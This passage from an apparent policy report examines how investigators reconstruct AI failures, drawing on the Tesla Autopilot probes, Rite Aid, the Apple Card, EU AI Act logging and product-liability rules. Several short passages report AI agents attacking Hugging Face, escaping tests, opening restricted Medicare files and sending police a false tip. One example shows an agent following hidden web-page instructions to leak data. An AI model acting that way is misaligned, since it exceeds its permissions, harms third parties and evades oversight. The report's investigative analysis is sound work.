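However, AI agents are also taking on longer tasks. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, or growing eightfold a year. If transcripts grew at the same rate, the cost of examining each token would have to fall by 87.5 per cent a year to keep the cost per transcript level. This assumption is pessimistic because these studies measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a better model may need fewer steps to do the same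 work.

More capable models can also be more expensive to test. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute was discussing tests of hacking ability, where a small computing budget can make a model look less capable than it is. The same problem could affect a replay. If an agent caused harm after a week of work and investigators can afford only an hour per rerun, they may never see the behaviour that caused it.

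Automation will probably reduce the work of auditing loan decisions, because an application does not get longer when the model improves and the same replay tools can serve every later dispute. The outlook for agents is worse. The slowest part of the Hugging Face inquiry was checking summaries that the investigators could not fully trust, and if summaries were easier to produce, there would be more of them to check. In both cases, automation does little to reduce the cost of access, which depends on lawyers and on the company's willingness to cooperate.

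### When the audited company pays

A company under investigation can help by supplying transcripts, computing power and staff who know the system, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face inquiry. But an investigator who depends on that help has a reason not to offend the company, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

Raji and colleagues describe how audits that companies commission can go wrong. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. HireVue controlled how the findings were released, which led to conflicting accounts of them. A good result can also distract from other problems. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy for every demographic group under a civil liberties organisation's test method, but this did not address the legal challenges to how it had collected people's photographs.

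The DSA regulates the auditor's contract to prevent such conflicts. Its rules, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, forbid fees that depend on the result, exclude firms that have audited the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and bar auditors from selling the platform other services for 12 months after the audit.

The platform still chooses its auditor. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that the social network X replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO for the second year. BDO followed an industry group's guidance and withheld judgement on every obligation the Commission was investigating, presumably the ones on which an independent opinion mattered most.

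Withheld judgements also make the overall results harder to interpret. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that negative opinions in DSA audits fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the first and second years, while fully positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. These shares and the share of positive opinions with comments add up to 100 per cent in both years, so they seem to exclude cases in which the auditor gave no opinion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from auditors giving no opinion on the hardest questions.

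A levy on AI developers could pay for investigators chosen by the regulator rather than by the developers. Kroet (2025) reports that the European Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million in DSA supervisory fees in 2024, mainly to cover enforcement the following year. The assumed $7.2 million cost of investigating 44 agent incidents would be a small fraction of that sum. Developers might still resist a levy, since several platforms have gone to court over the DSA fees.

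A pooled fund collects money from several donors so that no single company pays for its own audit. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation that would let companies and charities support the US standards agency that houses CAISI, for example by paying for fellowships. Such a fund could bring in scarce specialists quickly. But contributions, unlike a levy, would be voluntary, so a company could stop giving after a damaging report.

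Public funding also carries risks. According to ABC News, officials recently asked the American center to report informally to a White House office, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Some critics worry that politics could influence its findings. A fixed budget and a legal duty to publish would protect an investigator from pressure by both the government and the companies.

None of these arrangements gives investigators access. Investigators with independent funding could have paid for the computing in the Hugging Face inquiry, but they would still have needed OpenAI's permission to read the transcripts. Farley and Lansang propose that governments make audits compulsory and oversee the professional auditors who do them. A compulsory audit would solve more of the problem than a fund alone, provided the regulator, not the company, chose the auditor.

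### What insurers could require

Insurers already carry much of the risk from AI agents. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers or underwriters, report that most of it falls under existing cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that doesn't keep adequate logs, which gives it leverage that most outsiders lack. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

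To write the report, auditors would first reconstruct the incident from the logs and then sort its causes into three categories from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. System factors include training data and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task and any material the agent read. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent interpreted information, made decisions or acted. If an agent reads hidden instructions on a web page and then sends private data to a stranger, all three may have contributed, and recording only that the agent made a mistake would not help anyone prevent a similar incident.

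Investigators would also examine the company's decisions, including whether it ignored warnings from earlier tests. Trout and colleagues give this as much weight as the technical analysis. They consider circuit tracing and similar methods impractical in the near term because researchers disagree about their reliability and model providers would have to give outsiders extensive access.

An insurance contract can narrow the question of what caused a failure. Suppose a policy covers mistakes in a company's own software but excludes false statements that originate in another firm's language model. To decide a claim, the insurer could run the same prompts on the language model alone. If the false statement appears again, the model is the likelier source. If it doesn't, the insurer can check the company's instructions, its fine-tuning data and the documents its software retrieved. Claims staff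 would need enough technical knowledge to question the forensic report. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify the full procedure.

Insurers can also discourage thorough investigation. After cyberattacks, some insurers and their customers have relied more on lawyers than on engineers, and have withheld forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to change liability and court disclosure rules so that companies gain less from hiding what they find. An insurer also saves money if the cause falls under an exclusion, so a policyholder who pays for a second opinion needs access to the same logs.

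## How regulators have investigated opaque systems

Regulators usually need to establish whether a product is unsafe, whether a company treated people unfairly or whether it took reasonable care. They can often do this without working out how a network reached its decisions. Investigators of the Uber crash relied on logs and design documents, and other authorities have based findings on crash patterns, false alarms and lending statistics.

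### Tesla's Autopilot and the driver's attention

In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces US vehicle safety law, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot. This driver-assistance system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to supervise. According to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, the agency acted because crashes had accumulated, including collisions at scenes where emergency crews were working. The investigation came to focus on whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive.

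NHTSA (2022) demanded data from Tesla on a list of crashes, including the warnings each driver had received, whether the car had detected hands on the wheel, and how the driver had steered and braked. It also asked which neural network the car was using just before impact. An investigator would need that information to replay the crash, but NHTSA did not ask for the network itself.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators studied 446 of them in detail, using video, data logs and the recorders that store a car's movements around a crash. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, though they had video and logs for some.

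| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| There was too little data to judge | 131 |
| Autopilot was not fully in use, or the crash was unrelated | 81 |
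| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, another Tesla system | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

NHTSA based its finding on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of these collisions and more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

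These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out drivers who avoided one by paying attention. They show that many of the drivers who crashed were inattentive, but not that Autopilot had made them so. NHTSA had better evidence of Autopilot's role. The drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so the checks were too easy to pass. The agency also compared Autopilot with competing systems and concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier. For example, when a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering, whereas the other systems let the driver steer and then resumed.

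NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Tesla had not received data on some Autopilot crashes through its own connection to the cars. The agency therefore relied on what had happened in each crash rather than simply comparing Tesla's number of reports with other manufacturers'.

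In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the driver warnings and controls through a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024, after two years and eight months. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it too much. The agency linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

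That finding does not explain why the software failed in any one crash. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the lorry. It published no account of how the network processed the images of the lorry. An engineer who wanted the car to brake next time would need that information, although it would not have changed the finding about driver attention.

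### Whether the recall solved the problem

When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), sent to Tesla less than five months after the recall, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override of the steering. NHTSA also tested the warnings with the driver-monitoring camera covered and found no difference in when they began.

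Twenty crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of these kinds, but the rate may still have fallen. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update. A lower rate could have several explanations. Tesla had released other updates, including one to reduce skidding crashes, and had changed the sensitivity of one of the recall's attention checks. Owners could also turn off one of the new safeguards.

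Rare crashes make this kind of comparison slow. If crashes happen independently and an unrepaired system would have had an average of k crashes over a certain mileage, the probability of seeing none by luck is

e⁻ᵏ

If three crashes are expected over a period, the chance of seeing none is about 5 per cent. If a fault had caused nine crashes in two years, or three every eight months on average, investigators would need eight months without a crash, at the same monthly mileage, to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. They would still not know whether the repair had removed the fault or only made it less frequent. Replaying the original crashes on the old and new software could give an answer sooner, but only for those situations.

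### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

NHTSA has since asked for more information about the software itself. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving, which also requires a driver's supervision but can handle city streets. The system allegedly fails to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver in time. In March 2026 the agency began a more detailed stage of the investigation, reviewing nine crashes, one of them fatal.

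According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began work on an update to its visibility detection the day after the report. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The timing suggests that Tesla saw a problem but does not show what caused the crash. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

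In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a much more technical set of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, it asked for the size of the training and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the safeguard. It also asked how often each version had been right and wrong. From those counts, investigators can calculate the share of dangerous scenes that the software missed:

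missed scenes ÷ (missed scenes + detected scenes)

If the software missed 200 of 1,000 dusty scenes and Tesla had trained it on very few other dusty scenes, a lack of training examples would be a plausible cause. Testing this would require retraining the network with more of them. The agency asked Tesla to describe its algorithms but did not request the weights, so it could not retrain or rerun the network itself. It left the most important causal test to Tesla, the company under investigation, by asking it to judge for each crash whether a newer way of processing camera images would have helped.

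Some other questions concerned Tesla's conduct. NHTSA asked for emails and meeting notes about an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which seemed relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. It also listed 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each was accurate. Such records could show that Tesla knew of a weakness or misled drivers, even if nobody worked out how the network's computations led to a crash. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026.

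NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using Full Self-Driving. It had 62 complaints by December, and *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the agency extended Tesla's deadline for answers by five weeks, to 23 February 2026. The public sees only part of the evidence in such cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal records in November, but redactions limited what anyone outside the agency could learn from them.

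### Rite Aid's false matches

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its US stores from 2012 to 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. The software compared shoppers' faces with a database and alerted employees when it found a match. Most entries in the database carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". According to the law firm Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, this instruction meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

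In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused Rite Aid of failing to take reasonable measures to protect shoppers. Employees had detained people, searched them or reported them to the police, in many cases because of a false facial recognition match.

Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking how often its alerts were wrong, so it had no reliable error rate to give the FTC. But its employees had recorded thousands of false matches, and the alerts contained other signs of error. According to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, the software sometimes matched shoppers with people whom Rite Aid had added to the database thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of stores. A single distant match could be correct, because people travel, but if one person appears to visit dozens of stores across the country, most of those matches are probably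 wrong.

The rest of the evidence concerned what Rite Aid had not done. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to test the software's accuracy, prevent the use of poor images or properly train the employees who acted on alerts. Its two suppliers had expressly declined to guarantee the accuracy of their matching. In a later version of the system, employees were supposed to report bad matches, but Rite Aid did not make sure that they did.

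Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for five years, so the allegations never went to trial. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, the company said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began investigating. Rite Aid stopped in 2020, so the investigation must have lasted less than four years.

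Nobody established publicly why the software confused any particular shopper with a suspect. The FTC also found that false matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The software might have been less accurate for their faces, or the images from those stores might have been worse. The FTC did not have to choose between the two explanations, because a proper test could have revealed the problem in either case. But to prove that testing would have prevented a particular shopper's arrest, an investigator would have to show both that Rite Aid failed to test the system and that the results would have led the company to fix or withdraw it in time.

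### The Apple Card and the average applicant

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences, and the New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, discriminated against women.

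The department obtained documents and data from Goldman Sachs and Apple, and analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New York. It compared how the bank had treated men and women with similar finances. In its simplest form, a statistical test of this kind estimates the numbers a to e in

credit limit = a + b × woman + c × credit score + d × income + e × debt

where "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If b is −500, women receive $500 less on average than men with the same credit score, income and debt. If b is close to zero, the data show no such gap.

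In March 2021, after about 16 months, the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Nothing published shows that the lending model was a deep network, and it may have been a conventional scoring formula. The comparison would have worked the same way for either, because it uses only the inputs and decisions.

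This kind of test has two weaknesses. US lenders generally may not ask card applicants for their sex, so analysts often have to infer it, for example from first names. If 5 per cent of the people in each inferred group are misclassified, a true gap of 10 percentage points will be measured as 9. The test also cannot detect unfairness in the other inputs. If women have lower credit scores because of past discrimination, comparing women and men with equal scores will not reveal that discrimination.

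A finding of no discrimination across 400,000 applicants also cannot explain one woman's credit limit. The bank attributed the disputed decisions to ordinary factors such as credit scores, debts and income. That may well be correct, but confirming it for her would require rerunning her application with those inputs changed. The statistical test measured how the bank treated women as a group, which was the subject of the legal allegation, but the couple had asked why their own limits differed.

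### The 2026 inquiries into AI agents

The FTC is now investigating AI developers whose agents have broken into other organisations' systems. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry, which concerns possible harm to consumers, began in the summer of 2026 and that the agency confirmed it on 30 September. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC may therefore be able to obtain the unpublished version of METR's report on the attack.

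In mid-October the FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to question senior executives under oath. It will also send demands to other organisations, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. None of these accounts mentions a request to run the models or examine their weights.

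Documents and testimony are well suited to answering questions about the companies. They could show whether managers knew that agents were escaping from tests, how they responded, and whether they told customers that the products were safe. OpenAI has admitted that it missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC could compare that admission with internal messages from the time, which the outside investigators had no power to demand.

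Establishing what an agent was trying to do is harder. Engadget reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. A log can prove that the agent sent the message, but it isn't enough by itself to determine whether the agent had confused a fictional case with a real one, was following an instruction hidden in a document, or had information that the tip was false and sent it anyway. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

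An Australian inquiry into an OpenAI agent that opened non-public files of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, faces the same difficulty. Access logs could show which files the agent opened and when. To judge whether it had disregarded a restriction, investigators would need the transcript, which would show whether the agent had been given that restriction. They could then rerun the agent with the restriction stated more clearly. If it still opened the files in most runs, misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation. This test requires access to the same model, and OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face case after the attack.

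### When the outcomes look acceptable

Critics can object that these methods may let a company escape scrutiny as long as its results look acceptable. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas braked suddenly at speed with nothing in front of them. It closed the inquiry partly because the cases had shown little danger to drivers, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect. Whatever made the cars brake could still cause a serious crash in heavier traffic.

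Averages can hide faults as well. Suppose a lending model wrongly cuts the credit limits of 1,000 women by $2,000 and wrongly raises those of 1,000 other women by the same amount. The average for women does not change, so comparing it with the average for men would not reveal the errors. Poor records can also make outcomes look better than they are, as gaps in Tesla's labelling may have done.

A company's liability often does not depend on how its model works. If a law requires reasonable care, a company can break it by failing to test its software or by ignoring complaints. Rite Aid's lack of records was part of the case against it, so the company could not benefit from failing to count its mistakes. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in hacking tests should be liable for any resulting harm. Under such a rule, an investigator would have to connect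 the agent to the harm but would not need to explain the agent's reasoning.

Some rules are even simpler to check. In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition, supported by three links to video footage, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant it (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). If the footage reliably shows a car exceeding the limit while the zone was active, the car was speeding, whether its software misread the sign or did not check for one.

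This reply is convincing when harm has already happened or a company has clearly neglected its duties. It is weaker when a company has tested its product carefully and kept good records but missed a rare fault that has not yet hurt anyone. A regulator would then have to test unusual inputs or examine the model to find the fault before it causes an accident.

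## What the law can require of developers and users

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could read the transcripts because OpenAI agreed. A rejected loan applicant or an injured customer can rarely persuade a company to open its records. The law can shift the cost of reconstructing what happened. It can require companies to keep evidence and show it to an authority, or to explain a decision to the person it affected. In some claims, a court can also presume that part of the victim's case is true, so the company has to pay for the reconstruction if it wants to prove otherwise.

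### Logs and incident reports

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. The Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Cars are mostly outside the Act, because the EU regulates them through vehicle safety law.

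Under Article 12, a high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A credit model's logs must make it possible to spot risks and monitor how the system operates. Nobody could replay a decision from the time, score and outcome alone, but a lender might argue that logging those is enough to comply.

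Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. The provider must report once there is a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, even if it does not yet have a full explanation. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, a rule that protects the evidence needed for replay.

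Most of these requirements are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their logging duties. For some uses, including credit assessment, the rules are postponed to December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

| Duty or power | Whom it concerns | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging, and keeping the logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
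| Incident reports, access for authorities and explanations of individual decisions | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, but with little effect before the dates above |
| Incident reports | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Information requests and evaluations by the European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
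| Orders from the AI Office to keep data, give access or explain a system | Companies whose systems the Office supervises | 2 August 2026 |

The second row is odd because the amendment postponed only part of the Act. The articles on incident reports, access and individual explanations have formally applied since August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply yet. The amendment also exempts a high-risk system in use before the postponed date until its design changes significantly. A lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid all these duties indefinitely. Disputes seem likely over whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

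### Opening a system to the authorities

Dehghantanha and Homayoun noted that providers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence to outside investigators. Article 74 of the AI Act creates part of one by letting national authorities demand a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

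The source code for a deep network describes how the layers fit together and how training works, but the model's behaviour depends on the weights. An authority that had the code but not the weights could not rerun a refused application. Article 74 does not mention weights, although an authority may be able to obtain them through its more general powers over products.

The amendment gives broader powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The Office can order a company to provide access to its system and explain it. It can also order the company to keep any data needed to check compliance, which could stop a developer from deleting logs after 30 days. During an inspection, officials can copy records, question staff and seal premises. A company that obstructs them faces a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual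 turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, the penalty would be up to €5 million a day.

The Office can also recover the full cost of its work on a breach from the company responsible, including the cost of hiring outside experts to read thousands of transcripts. If the Office finds no breach, the public pays for the work.

These powers cover only some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. National authorities remain responsible for a bank's own credit model. The Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so an injured person cannot count on getting its file. She could still read its published decision that the company broke the rules.

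The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie most chatbots and agents. It can ask the developer for documents and other information. If the answers are not enough, or if the model may pose a Europe-wide risk, the Commission can evaluate the model and demand access to it through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release. The main internal model in the Hugging Face case might therefore have been outside these rules, even though it was the one outsiders most needed to run.

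### A phone contract for €10 a month

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union defined what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the company Dun & Bradstreet.

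Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had, namely that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". There were signs that this account was untrue. The score she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

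A court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in another court. A court-appointed expert concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. To check these, she would also need a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

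The Court of Justice, however, held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, because CK could not use either to contest the decision. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that the company could meet the standard by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

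Dun & Bradstreet also could not withhold information simply by claiming it was a trade secret. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

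The ruling binds national courts facing a similar issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK's own case still had to go back to a court in Vienna, more than five years after the first judgment in her favour, over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would pursue a claim that far, so this right will mostly depend on authorities enforcing it and companies complying without a lawsuit.

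Even for a deep network, investigators can produce the explanation the Court suggested by rerunning the application with one item changed. An authority can check the company's answer the same way. If the company tells an applicant that she would have qualified with €2,000 less debt, one rerun shows whether that is true, provided the company has kept her data and the version of the model it used. Dun & Bradstreet's system seems to have been a scoring formula, so the case did not test this on a deep network.

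Many changes to the input could reverse a decision, and the company can choose which to mention. The authority would therefore need to test other changes, such as a different district, as well as the one the company reported.

A court that required an account of the network's internal mechanism would be asking for much more. Circuit tracing gave Anthropic's own researchers a satisfying result on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But such a demand is unlikely because the Court insists on a short, intelligible explanation.

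### Article 86 and American refusal notices

Data protection law covers only decisions made solely by automated means, although the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Once Article 86 of the AI Act takes practical effect, people will be able to ask for an explanation even if an employee made the final decision, as long as the decision was based on a listed high-risk system and significantly affected them. The deployer will have to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right will apply only where other EU law does not already provide it.

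A bank can describe the system's role from its own procedures, for example by saying that an officer saw the score and refused everyone below 600. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain if another company supplied the model, because the bank may have only grey-box access and could need the supplier's help to find out why an applicant scored 580.

In the United States, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have long required lenders to give an applicant the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against her.

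A lender can easily state the main reason for its decision, but that reason is a weak basis for an audit. The rules, as interpreted, let lenders compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just qualified, so the main reason can depend on which group the lender chooses. An applicant who is given "length of residence" as the reason also does not know whether another six months would be enough.

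| | EU data protection law | Article 86 of the AI Act | US refusal notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Decisions made solely by automated means | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | Credit refusals by any method |
| Must explain | How the system actually used the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
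| What can supply it | Reruns with changed data | Records of the procedure, plus reruns | A ranking of inputs against a baseline |
| Main weakness | The company chooses which changes to report | The deployer may depend on its supplier | The reason need not say what would have led to approval |

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the lender's duty comes from the statute and its regulation, which make no exception for models that the lender cannot explain. The regulation also generally requires lenders to keep applications, and the information they used to judge them, for 25 months, which is over four times the minimum period for logs under the AI Act.

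### An injury claim without an explanation of the network

The law can also change who has to prove what. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without requiring proof that they were careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The law firm CMS notes that many respondents to the public consultation saw the burden of proof as an obstacle in the old system.

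Suppose a woman buys a robot lawnmower in April 2027. Its camera and neural network are supposed to stop the blades when a person is near. While she is weeding, the mower runs over her hand, and her medical bills and lost earnings come to €8,000. Under the earlier assumptions, an audit like the one of the refused loan would cost about $16,000, which is more than she could recover.

She starts by showing that her claim is plausible, using her medical records, the manual and a neighbour's video. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the mower's log, its software version and the results of safety tests. It can also protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would rule out a disk containing millions of activations.

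If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the mower was defective. The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that the mower obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, for example by driving over a person it was supposed to avoid. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect, as a cut hand is here.

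Suppose instead that the video is unclear and the log shows only that the software labelled her a "shrub" two seconds before contact. She may be unable to prove that the blades kept turning because of this label. The court must still presume the defect, the causal link or both if she shows they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. She does not have to explain why the network labelled her a shrub.

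The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It could replay the recorded video and show that the software recognised her and stopped the blades, and that she restarted the mower by hand. If she was partly at fault, the court may reduce her compensation. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a later software update introduced the defect, if it controlled that update.

Manufacturers of opaque systems could benefit from a defence that excludes liability for defects nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If a mower's neural network fails to detect people who are kneeling, ordinary testing could have revealed the defect. But if the network fails only on a rare combination of light, clothing and posture, the manufacturer might argue that no known method could have found the fault. EU countries may limit this defence, so the outcome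 could depend on where the injured person lives.

Deleted logs are another weak point. She generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. The manufacturer has to disclose only evidence it still has, so lawfully deleting a log might not count as a failure to disclose. Under the directive's preamble, a court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging. This helps her if the mower never kept a log, but helps less if the log was kept for seven months and then deleted.

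The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so it does not help someone whom an AI system refuses a loan. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over AI. An applicant who suspects ethnic discrimination has better prospects, because under EU equality law a strong enough pattern of refusals can shift the burden of proof to the lender.

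### Paying for harm a firm did not cause

The argument for shifting the burden is that the manufacturer chose the technology, controls most of the evidence and can spread the cost across its customers. The directive, as quoted by the National Law Review, gives the reason that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person". EU courts had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the device itself was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and caused the harm, even without scientific consensus.

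Critics can object that a firm may have to pay for injuries it did not cause. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 owners of robot mowers are injured each year whatever the software, and a faulty network raises the number to 25. The share of injuries that the fault caused is

(25 − 10) ÷ 25 = 60 per cent

The directive sets no percentage for "likely", but a court could reasonably accept 60%. If all 25 owners win, the manufacturer pays for 10 injuries that would have happened anyway. If each owner has to prove the cause and none can, it pays for none of the 15 injuries it did cause. Both rules are inaccurate because nobody can tell which injuries the manufacturer caused.

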